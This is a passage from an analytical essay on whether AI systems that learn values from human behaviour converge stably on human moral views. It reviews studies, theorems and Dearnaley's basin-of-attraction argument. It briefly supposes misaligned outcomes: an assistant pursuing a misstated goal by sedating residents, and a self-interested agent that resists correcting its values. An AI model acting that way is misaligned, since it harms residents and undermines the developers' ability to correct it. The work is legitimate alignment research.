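The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. An agent that only copied people could not have done this, since nobody in the training data had donated money. But the researchers linked onions to money by hand, and finding that link is a large part of what we would want the agent to do itself. They also didn't ask people from the two groups to play the donation game. If people's giving didn't follow the same pattern, the agent would be culturally misaligned by Oliveira and colleagues' own account.

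The experiment did not test continual learning. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, presented the work as a first demonstration that agents could potentially "continually learn" their values from people. The published abstract drops "continually", which is more accurate because the researchers trained each agent on a fixed set of first-round games. The later rounds would have made a good test, because participants who received help from the program in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, and an agent that kept learning from them should have started to share more too. The use that Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Washington (2025) announcement does not require continual learning either, since a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's data before deploying it there.

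### Several values at once

Real choices usually involve more trade-offs than honesty against comfort. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns in two steps. It first uses examples that experts have compared to learn what each value means in a given setting, such as how far a car journey serves comfort or sustainability. It then infers from a person's actions how much weight they put on each value.

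In an example from the paper, a short route through town scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the town and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency, the value she cares about most. Anyone who inferred her top priority from that trip alone would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability.

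The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. With firefighters who balanced professional procedure against saving lives above all else, it recovered the weights almost exactly (0.401 and 0.601 for an agent with 0.4 and 0.6). It was less accurate with drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. One driver put no weight on saving fuel, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on saving time, and the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still reproduced the driver's routes because the roads that save time on this map also tend to save fuel, so further observation of this driver on these roads could not distinguish a preference for saving time from one for saving fuel.

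The error would matter once the roads changed. Suppose a new road is equally comfortable, saves one unit of time and burns four more units of fuel. The driver gains 0.67 and takes it. The learner, using its own weights, counts a gain of 0.45 and a loss of 0.60, and stays on the old road. In a care home, honesty and respect for residents may go together nearly every morning, so the assistant could badly misjudge the balance between them and make no bad predictions until the two conflict.

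The test was also easy in one respect, because simulating the agents let the researchers give the algorithm each agent's full decision rule, which is the probability of each action in each situation. Someone watching real drivers would have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of trips.

A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), deals with groups. It assumes that people in a society roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. The algorithm sorts people into clusters with similar weights and trains a separate way of acting for each cluster. This avoids the problem of the two towns whose average view matched neither. However, the algorithm relies on showing each simulated person pairs of action sequences and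 asking which they prefer, overall and for each value separately.

The algorithm first learns from a fixed set of answers, then starts acting and keeps asking about what it does. In a simulated fire with 15 firefighters, it predicted an average of 97% of each firefighter's preferences on new pairs, compared with 92% for a version that stopped asking after the fixed set. In a driving world with 28 agents, the figures were 91% and 77%. The versions differed more in behavior: agents trained only on the fixed set performed badly in both worlds, because the rewards they had learned were a poor guide outside that set, while those that kept asking performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true rewards.

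This somewhat supports the idea that continued learning keeps an agent's values close to those of the people it serves. But the algorithm that kept collecting answers also received more of them in total, which may explain part of its advantage. The simulated people also never changed their minds while it learned.

### From knowing people's values to holding them

Bayes' rule gives the assistant only a belief about the carer, that she probably puts comfort first. For the assistant to put comfort first too, somebody has to add a rule that makes it adopt the values it infers.

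In the cooking experiment, the researchers inferred what each group found rewarding, then chose to train an agent to seek the same rewards. They could have used the inferred rewards only to predict who would share. In the donation game, they also added a penalty for running out of money, which they thought sensible but had not inferred from any participant's play, so the finished agent acted on a mixture of learned and added values.

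Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the rule explicit. They suppose that a learner has preferences about which values to hold, which they call meta-values. One of these, external alignment, leads the learner to bring its values close to those of the people it cares about:

score of a set of values = −(sum over people of how much the learner values that person × squared distance between the learner's values and theirs)

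The learner scores best when its values are an average of other people's, weighted by how much it values each person. If Anna gives honesty a weight of 0.8, Ben gives it 0.4 and the learner values Anna three times as much as Ben, it will settle on (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7. If it valued them equally, it would settle on 0.6 from the same observations.

The values a learner adopts can change whose values it adopts next. A child in the model who is at first attached only to one caregiver takes on the caregiver's values. If those include loyalty to the group, the child begins to care about other members of the group and then moves towards their values too. In the simulations, children with a strong attachment ended up with the caregiver's values, while those with a weak one ended up nearer the group's average. Learners attached to a moral exemplar took on the exemplar's impartial concern for everyone.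 The researchers note that a charismatic dictator could narrow people's concern in the same way.

The second meta-value, internal alignment, makes a learner adjust its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. The researchers' example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, a runaway slave, and revises the principles by which Jim didn't count. A learner with this meta-value can arrive at values that nobody around it holds. An assistant built with external alignment alone can only blend the values of the people it watches. This helps the stability argument, but it also means that such an assistant in 1500 could not have worked out that witch hunts were wrong unless someone it watched already thought so.

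An assistant can learn all of a person's values and still behave differently from her. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the paper on societies, argue that software agents should consistently follow the values they have learned, although people sometimes lapse. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a carer who puts honesty first still lies 27% of the time. An assistant that has exactly her values and always takes the best option never recommends a lie. If her lies were lapses, the assistant does what she would have wanted to do. But perhaps she lied only on mornings when Mrs Hale was already in tears. In that case she was making a distinction that is in neither of the assistant's hypotheses, and the assistant has treated her judgement as noise.

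### Whether any deployed system learns this way

The research offers no clear example of a deployed system that learns its values from people and goes on learning from what they do. The paper on societies, from February 2026, calls implementations of value learning "scarce", and the exceptions it lists are research projects. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' paper on individuals reports no proposal that deals with the whole problem, and leaves to future work how well its model of choice fits people outside a simulation. Oliveira and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their method can work in real time with new groups of people. These technical papers don't survey commercial products, so they can't rule out that a company is already running such a system.

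The post-training of language models is partly similar, and the paper on societies places it in the same family of methods as its own. But in post-training the developer asks people to compare answers, whereas the care-home assistant would watch what people do while they are busy with something else. Asking gets closer to what people judge right, but it is slower and more expensive. The 2026 papers used simulated people for both approaches, with no limit on how often they would answer, and the paper on societies says that real applications will need fewer questions.

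## Why the values should settle near those of the people observed

Each observation moves the care-home assistant's learned values only a little, whether it watches carers or asks them. The stability argument depends on where the values end up after thousands of these small changes, and a model with a single number is enough to work that out.

### A model with one number

Let a be the weight the assistant gives to honesty when honesty conflicts with comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts at a0, the weight that its training gave it. Each observed action supplies a signal h, which is the weight on honesty that the carer's choice seems to express. (The model takes for granted the inference that turns a choice into a number.) After each observation, the software applies this rule:

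new a = a + r(h − a) + k(a0 − a)

The first term closes a fraction r of the gap between the assistant's weight and the signal, so r is the learning rate. The second term pulls the weight back towards its starting value with strength k.

Suppose a0 is 0.6, the signal is always 0.8, r is 0.1 and k is 0.05. The first observation raises a by 0.02, and the anchor does nothing because a is still at its starting value. The second raises it by 0.018, but the anchor takes back 0.001, which leaves a at 0.637. As a rises, the signal pulls less and the anchor pulls more. The weight stops moving where the two pulls cancel:

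r(h − a) = k(a − a0), so a = (r h + k a0)/(r + k)

With these numbers, a settles at (0.08 + 0.03)/0.15, or about 0.73. This is an average of the signal and the starting value, weighted by r and k. Without an anchor, a settles at 0.8, whatever its starting value.

The distance to the resting point shrinks by the same factor, 1 − r − k, at every step.

| Observations | a without an anchor | a with an anchor (k = 0.05) |
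|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Without an anchor, an assistant that started at 0.1 would also reach 0.8, so a bad start would only delay it. With the anchor, it would settle at 0.57. The pull is also strongest when a is furthest from 0.8. If a software fault knocked the unanchored assistant from 0.8 down to 0.2, the next observation would raise its weight by 0.06, and after 20 observations it would be back at 0.73.

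Real signals vary from carer to carer and from day to day. Suppose they average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each is independent of the last. Then a never quite stops moving. Each step shrinks the existing variance of a by the factor (1 − r − k)² and adds r² times the variance of the signal. In the long run these balance:

variance of a = (1 − r − k)² × variance of a + r² × variance of the signal

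With no anchor, this gives a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(r/(2 − r)), or about 0.05, so the assistant's weight on honesty stays between 0.7 and 0.9 most of the time. The anchor reduces the standard deviation slightly, to 0.04.

A lower learning rate reduces the spread much more but slows learning. At r = 0.01 the spread is only 0.014, and the assistant needs 69 observations to halve a gap that takes about 7 at r = 0.1. The spread also depends on whether the observations are independent. If difficult days come in runs, so that each signal has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the spread at r = 0.1 rises from 0.05 to 0.14, even though the average signal is still 0.8. Someone who tested the assistant at the end of a bad month could easily mistake this fluctuation for value drift.

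None of this yet says anything about human moral views. Let m be the weight that the carers would give to honesty on reflection. Subtracting m from the resting point gives the assistant's final error:

a − m = [r(h − m) + k(a0 − m)]/(r + k)

The final error is a weighted average of the error in the observations and the error in the starting value, so it can't be larger than the worse of the two. If m is 0.7, the observations are 0.1 too high and the starting value is 0.1 too low. The anchored assistant ends up only 0.03 too high, while the unanchored one ends up 0.1 too high. If m is 0.9, both sources are too low, and the anchor increases the error from 0.1 to 0.17. Whether a developer should add an anchor therefore depends on which source is the better guide to what people judge right, which can't be determined from the assistant's log.

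The model also assumes that the average signal is constant and unaffected by the assistant. If people's views change, h changes, and if the assistant influences the carers, h depends on a. Either can alter the result.

### Values moving during real training

Real models move towards the values in their training data, if the data express any. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each) through the two usual stages of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses example answers, and the second, preference training, uses pairs of answers with one marked as better.

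The researchers asked the models 550 questions at many points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

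When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support rose by 0.15. Both changes matched the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. This fits the one-number model, in which *a* moves towards *h* whatever *h* is. But the neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, so the Llama model largely learned another model's values.

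Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms. PPO first trains a separate model to score answers as people would, then adjusts the language model to increase this quantity:

average score of the answers − β × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

DPO skips the separate scoring model and learns directly from the pairs, using the fine-tuned model as a reference. SimPO uses no reference model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. On one of the datasets, DPO shifted no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration, so the researchers' description of the changes as minimal doesn't fit every result.

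Bhatia and colleagues suspected the data were responsible. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, tone or length, and hardly at all in the values they expressed. To test this, they generated a pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and the other opposing it. They then trained the Llama model with either the supporting or the opposing answers marked as preferred.

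On immigration, DPO now raised support by 0.53 when the supporting answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only partway, because the fine-tuned model rarely took that side. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO hardly moved the model in either case, changing support by 0.00 and −0.02. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, and the answers shifted more when they reduced β. The penalty is an anchor in the sense used here, and at its usual strength it outweighed thousands of clear signals.

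Suppose that carers choose between two draft replies to Mrs Hale, both of which tell her that her husband will be along later, and they keep picking the warmer one. After a thousand such choices, the assistant has learned about warmth, but its learning rate for honesty is effectively zero because the drafts don't differ in honesty. Its weight on honesty would look stable, but only because nothing had tested it. If fine-tuning had set that weight wrong, the thousand choices would not have corrected it.

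The study measured small models' responses on political topics, not their choices when acting, and each stage used a fixed dataset. It is still good evidence that the number of human judgements matters less than whether those judgements distinguish between values.

### Two learners who come to agree

The one-number model assumes a pull towards the signal. Theorems about Bayesian learners reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions about the people but stronger ones about the learner.

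In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two learners who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of events will usually come to make the same predictions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, gives the theorem and its proof. Call the learners' beliefs P and Q. Each assigns a probability to every possible stream. The theorem needs one condition, which mathematicians call absolute continuity:

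if P gives an event probability 0, then Q gives it probability 0 too

When this holds in both directions, the learners "agree on what events are possible" (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*), though they can disagree by any amount about how probable those events are. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event after n observations. The theorem states that d shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability 1 under Q.

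The proof tracks the probability Q gave to the events so far, divided by the probability P gave them. If P is right, this ratio neither rises nor falls on average, and it eventually settles at a limit. If Q is right, the limit is above zero. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two learners must be making nearly the same predictions, because large differences between their predictions would keep changing it.

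In the care home, let Q be the process that actually produces the carers' choices, and P the assistant's beliefs about those choices. The assistant's starting beliefs can be inaccurate, as long as they don't rule out anything the carers might really do.

QuantEcon's simulation gives an idea of the speed. Two learners watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. Both learn by a rule much like the one-number model without an anchor:

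new forecast = old forecast + (outcome − old forecast)/(9 + number of flips so far)

The learning rate falls from 0.1 at the first flip to below 0.002 by the 600th. This lets the noise fade but makes the learner slow to respond to a later change. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next one differ by only about 0.01. But d has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because it covers all future flips, and a small disagreement about the coin can show up in any of them. After n flips, d is roughly 5.85/√n, so it would take nearly 14,000 flips to reach 0.05.

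The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this coin, because both learners spread their belief over every possible bias and so give zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 65%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why they still agree in the end.

Without absolute continuity, the learners may never agree. Suppose one assistant is certain that carers tell the truth 60% of the time, and another is certain that it is 80%. Each assigns probability zero to the long-run rate the other expects, so d stays at 1, its maximum, however many choices they see.

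Merging also concerns predictions alone, so the assistant still needs a rule that makes it adopt the values it infers.

### Settling on the best wrong answer

The merging theorem covers learners whose beliefs leave room for what really happens. An assistant's list of candidate explanations will often leave the true one out. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens then. Under certain conditions, the learner's probabilities end up confined to a particular set of candidates. The set can contain more than one, and the probabilities needn't settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version for much larger families of candidates. They showed that the probability gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence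 from the truth:

divergence = sum over choices of (true probability of the choice) × log(true probability / candidate's probability)

In the case of Mrs Hale's husband, the honesty hypothesis predicts that the carers tell the truth 73% of the time, and the comfort hypothesis predicts 27%. Suppose they actually do so 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.04 for the honesty hypothesis and 0.24 for the comfort hypothesis, so the assistant becomes practically certain that its carers put honesty first and tell the truth 73% of the time. More observations will make it more certain without correcting this overestimate of 13 percentage points.

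A small change in the carers' conduct can also have a large effect. If they told the truth 51% of the time, the assistant would end up certain of the honesty hypothesis, though only after some thousands of observations. At 49%, it would end up certain of the comfort hypothesis. At exactly 50%, truths and lies would push the odds up and down equally often, and the assistant would swing forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. The one-number model avoids these abrupt changes because it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and a longer list of candidate hypotheses would help the Bayesian assistant in the same way.

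So a learner with a wrong model can settle firmly on values that differ from those of the people it watches. How much they differ depends on how well its best candidate describes human choice. Kleijn and van der Vaart also assume a random sample from one fixed distribution. The actions of learners with wrong models sometimes don't converge when those actions influence what the learners later see, as in the economic models in Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

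### An imitator that asks when unsure

If an agent acts while it learns, one early mistake can also lead to situations that the people it learned from would never have got into. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning avoided this problem by assuming that the world restarts after each attempt. That assumption doesn't hold in a care home, where Mrs Hale may still be frightened at lunch if the assistant's advice led to her being frightened at breakfast.

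In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for a world with no second attempts. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator makes a choice. Before acting, it selects every candidate whose probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

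Suppose two candidates qualify. One gives the carer a 0.7 probability of telling Mrs Hale the truth and a 0.3 probability of lying, and the other gives 0.5 for each. The lower figure is 0.5 for the truth and 0.3 for the lie, so the imitator tells the truth 50% of the time, lies 30% of the time and hands the question to the carer the remaining 20%. It acts alone more often as the surviving candidates agree more.

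Cohen and colleagues proved several guarantees. Let w be the probability that the imitator gave to the true model of the demonstrator at the start. Then:

probability that the true model always qualifies ≥ 1 − α/w

If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the true model stays in the running with a probability of at least 99%. There is also a limit on how much the imitator asks:

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

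Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking has to fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether. As long as the true model keeps qualifying, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. Another result is that an event, such as a disaster, that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result depends on what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, the assumption that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The assumption would fail if Mrs Hale took bad news better from a person than from a tablet.

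One test of the design used a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The agent specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the imitator starts with about half a million candidate models of her choices. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other taste 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps with a request.

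At step 1,000, for example, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.22 to a certain combination of features for the second client. Another model that still qualified assigned it 0.11, so the imitator cautiously used the lower figure.

The simulation did far better than the theory guarantees, since the formula gives a limit above 10^42 for this example. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are very loose when w is small, and they don't know whether better ones exist. They suggest letting the demonstrator make the first choices and using the probabilities after those choices as the starting ones, which would usually make w much larger. Pretraining might also raise w for the assistant, but only if general human records help it tell one carer's habits from another's.

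The harder assumption is that the list includes the true model. The researchers accept that this is often unrealistic, because a computer's model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a close approximation would keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

### Which conditions the results need

The four results rely on the seven conditions of the stability argument to different degrees.

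| Condition | One-number model | Merging predictions | Learner with a wrong model | Imitator that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good starting values | Only with an anchor | No, but the start must not rule out what people really do | No, but the candidates limit where it can settle | No, but the true model must be a candidate |
| 2. Updates move towards what the agent observes | Yes | Yes, by Bayes' rule | Yes, by Bayes' rule | Yes, by Bayes' rule |
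| 3. Actions reveal moral views | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Views change slowly | Yes | No, if the learner's beliefs allow for the change | Yes | No, if the true model includes the change |
| 5. The agent does not move people | Yes | No, if its beliefs allow for the influence | Yes | No, but the last guarantee needs fairness |
| 6. Representative observations, no forgetting | A steady average; old observations fade | No forgetting | A random sample, no forgetting | No forgetting |
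| 7. Nothing else changes the values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most. The results show only that an agent will come to predict, match or imitate what people do, so none of them requires people's actions to reveal their moral views. If being in a hurry leads a carer to lie to Mrs Hale on 30% of mornings, an imitator for which all the guarantees hold will converge on lying 30% of the time, whatever the carer thinks is right.

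The first row is more encouraging. The original argument required starting values close to human ones, while the theorems mostly require that the learner not rule out possibilities in advance. That condition is much easier to meet for a learner with an explicit list of possibilities, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a neural network, which has no such list to inspect.

### A pull towards what people would want

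In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), Roger Dearnaley argues that a capable AI that starts out nearly aligned will be drawn to full alignment, by which he means making the decisions that people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. That is a better standard than people's actual conduct. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same resting point. In the one-number model without an anchor, the basin is the whole scale from 0 to 1.

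Researchers have long recognised that an agent built as a value learner, like Dewey's, could have such a basin. Dearnaley extends the idea to any sufficiently capable agent whose goals are close enough to its makers', even if it wasn't built to learn values, because it could work out for itself that it ought to. He gives three requirements. The agent has to be willing to change how it ranks outcomes. The changes have to aim at what people want, so it must already care about that. And repeated changes have to make progress without taking it out of the basin, which he regards as a large scientific project in its own right.

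He sets out the reasoning in 23 steps, written from the AI's point of view. The agent is fallible, and so were the people who built it. A made object's purpose is what its makers would have intended if they had made no mistakes, so the agent's present values probably contain errors. It can't use those values to check themselves, because judged by them, any alternative will look worse. Judging by the alternative values would be just as biased in the other direction. So the agent has to study people for evidence about which set is closer to what its makers would want. It should also make sure that no revision leaves it unwilling to make more.

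Suppose the assistant ranks punctual showers first. If asked to judge a switch to respecting refusals, it would reject the switch because showers would become less punctual. Dearnaley thinks a clever enough agent would notice that it would have reached this answer whether or not the switch was a good idea, and would therefore ignore the answer. Schmidhuber's self-rewriting agents would instead keep the utility function they had.

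The obvious objection is that being able to predict the answer doesn't give the assistant a reason to change what it wants. It could accept every step of the argument about what its makers intended and still prefer punctual showers, because it cares about punctuality and not about their intentions. Dearnaley largely concedes this in his second requirement. His argument can only extend a concern for what people want that the agent already has.

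He also considers where the basin might end. An agent that cares only about its makers' interests would accept the argument and remove any self-interest it had. At the other extreme, an agent as self-interested as an evolved animal might agree that its self-interest was a design flaw but keep it anyway. Somewhere between these extremes is an unstable balance point, and an agent on either side of it moves further away.

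Some invented numbers make the difference from the earlier model clear. Let s be the agent's self-interest, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round of reflection changes it like this:

new s = s + 0.5 × s × (s − 0.3) × (1 − s)

An agent that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.192 and, with more reflection, continues towards 0. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.412 and continues towards 1. In the one-number model a poor start only delayed the outcome, but here the starting point decides it, so the first condition of the stability argument matters again. Dearnaley believes the balance point must lie well above zero, since it would take more than slight self-interest for the agent to defend something it recognised as a flaw. He has not measured where it lies in any real system.

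Pretraining makes this worse. Human writing is full of self-interest, and Dearnaley expects a language model trained on it to absorb some. He thinks a model left in that state would almost certainly be outside the basin. So the human data that puts the agent near human values, as the stability argument requires, might also stop it from improving on them. When he tried parts of the argument on GPT-4, now an old model, the model seemed to him close to the basin but perhaps not quite in it. He was mainly checking whether GPT-4 could reproduce the reasoning, and its ability to do that is weak evidence about how it would act.

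A commenter on Dearnaley's earlier post, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), couldn't find the argument for his suggestion that missing the basin would take a really bad mistake, and asked whether such mistakes might be normal for human projects at the first attempt. Dearnaley replied that working through these ideas had persuaded him that alignment was much easier than he had thought. The 23 steps explain why there might be a basin but are little help in estimating its width.

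Better learning corrects errors in the agent's estimate of its target, but not errors in the target itself. Suppose a developer tells the assistant to learn what keeps residents settled, when she means what keeps them well. As the assistant learns more about what settles people, it may discover that sedatives work. Dearnaley could reply that the assistant's purpose is what the developer should have intended, so it ought to look past her wording. That works if the assistant already treats her intention as the target, but if it treats her wording as the target, better learning takes it further from what she meant.

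LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page that Dearnaley helped to edit, adds that human values are somewhat changeable and that a powerful AI could affect them. If it did, the point at which the AI's values settle could move as those values change. The page also restricts the method to AI that could carry out a research programme on human beings. The care-home assistant does no such research, and only its log of what carers did moves its values towards human ones.

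## What people do is not always what they think right

An AI can learn people's moral views from a record of their actions only if people act on those views. Suppose 90% of a café's customers say that someone who gets too much change should give it back, but only 60% of customers do so when it happens to them. An assistant that learns to match their actions settles at 60%, exactly as the one-number model predicts. That is 30 percentage points below the share of customers who think the change should be returned.

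An assistant that infers values before adopting them might do better, because it can consider why 40% of customers keep the money. Under the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, a 60% chance of returning the change means that returning is worth about 0.4 more to people than keeping. That figure is a net value, which the assistant could split in two:

net value of returning = moral weight − pull towards keeping

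Many pairs of moral weight and pull fit the customers' actions equally well. One pair is a moral weight of 2.2 and a pull of 1.8, a difference of 0.4. The 2.2 is a natural guess because, with that weight and no pull, people would return the change 90% of the time, the same as the share who say they should.

| Moral weight | Pull towards keeping | Return the change now | Would return it with no pull | Would return it with twice the pull |
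|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.8 | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 62% | 57% |
| 5.0 | 4.6 | 60% | 99% | 1% |
| −1.0 | −1.4 | 60% | 27% | 86% |

In the last row, customers lean towards thinking it's fine to keep the money, but fear of a scene at the till pushes them towards returning it. All four rows predict the same log, so a longer log from the same café can't distinguish between them. The choice matters because an assistant wouldn't gain from keeping the money and should act on the moral weight alone, which ranges from −1 to 5 in the table.

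### How far conduct departs from judgement

Researchers have run the change experiment in real restaurants. Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013, *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*) tested 192 tables of diners in Israel, who received 10 or 40 shekels too much (about $3 or $12). Diners at 128 tables (67%) kept the extra money. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021, *A field experiment on dishonesty*) repeated the test in two restaurants in Brno, in the Czech Republic, where 153 of 219 customers (70%) gave the money back.

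An assistant that adopted the net value and always took the better option would return the change in Brno, where the net value is 0.8, and keep it in the Israeli restaurant, where it is −0.7. Neither experiment asked customers what they thought was right, and people in both places might well have given the same answer.

What people did also varied with circumstances that have little to do with right and wrong. In Brno, every regular customer who got 100 crowns too much returned the money, compared with 71% of first-time customers. Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv (2025), in *Groceries delivered by mistake*, added a $10 jar of coffee to supermarket deliveries in Tel Aviv to see who would phone to report it. Of 622 customers, all women, 517 never did. The jar was reported by 49% of those who had chosen their groceries in person and 10% of those who had ordered through an app.

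In Boltzmann terms, the net value of reporting differs by 2.2 between the two groups, as much as the whole moral weight in the café example. Tobol and colleagues think embarrassment explains much of the difference, because a customer who has met the delivery manager will have to face him again. The groups may also differ in their morals, since customers chose how to order. The experiment had no comparison group whose deliveries lacked an item, so some customers may have stayed silent because they never phone about any mistake. But a care-home assistant that learned honesty from app orders alone would still learn to keep the coffee.

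A laboratory experiment came closer to comparing what people think with what they do. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Paying £1 would cancel a shock, and paying less would weaken it. A random draw at the end could multiply the money they had left by up to ten. The participants had met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock, and after each decision they watched recorded video of the stranger's hand that they believed was live. Another 26 people read a short description of the set-up and said what they would do.

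People who only imagined the choice said they would keep an average of £1.53. Those who believed the shocks were real kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. However, the groups were small, and the imagined version was much less detailed, with only one question about the whole sum. Its participants also said what they would do, which is related to what they think is right but isn't the same.

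*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an older experiment by McNamee, which participants could interrupt to help a distressed person. In total, 57% did not help, but 72% said in interviews afterwards that helping had been the right thing to do. Even if all of the 43% who helped were among that 72%, 29% of participants did not do what they later called right.

*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* proposes another reading, that judgement and action form a unity, so the people who walked past judged at that moment that not helping was right. If so, their action did reveal a moral view, though a short-lived one. This does little to help the stability argument, which takes as its standard what people think when they stop to reflect. A calm interview is closer to that than a hurried moment in a corridor, but it may also have let people present themselves well.

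People can act differently from what they think right for reasons other than selfishness. In the footbridge dilemma, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing one man into its path. According to the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, most people judged by duty and would not push when they only considered this case, but acted to save the greater number when they faced it in a simulation. Other studies in the review conflict with one another. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that people judge an imagined case in a "cold" emotional state and act in a "hot" one, and that they predict the difference badly. A study of employees, *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, found that people who judged an act more favourably were more willing to cooperate, but noted that a lack of money, time, skill or opportunity can stop willing people from acting.

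What people do is still some evidence of what they think right. *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure* cites a meta-analysis of 111 studies in which moral identity, roughly how much being a good person matters to someone's sense of who they are, clearly predicted moral behaviour, though not very strongly. An AI that learns from what people do will therefore pick up some of their morals, but also a good deal of behaviour that comes from embarrassment, haste and temptation.

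### Many values behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has faced the problem from the start that different values can produce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) took behaviour that is already optimal and worked out every reward function that could explain it, of which there are always many. If customers who were given too much change always returned it, any values that score returning it at least as high as keeping it would fit. Even values that score everything at zero would fit, because every choice would then be equally good. Lecture slides by Mario Martin give the example of multiplying every reward by five, which changes no decision.

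Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying all of an agent's rewards by five would not change its behavior. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching the same person in enough different situations. But this reasoning assumes that people pursue their values perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and found an ambiguity that further observation cannot remove.

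They describe a person with two parts, a reward function R that scores outcomes and a planner p that turns those scores into behaviour:

behaviour = p(R)

The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further data can't help. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

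Suppose a diner returns 100 crowns of extra change but keeps 20. Most of us would say she values honesty and is lax about small sums. She may instead value nothing and just have these habits. Or she may value honesty with large sums and profit from small ones, and act on those values perfectly. She may even want to do the exact opposite and fail every time.

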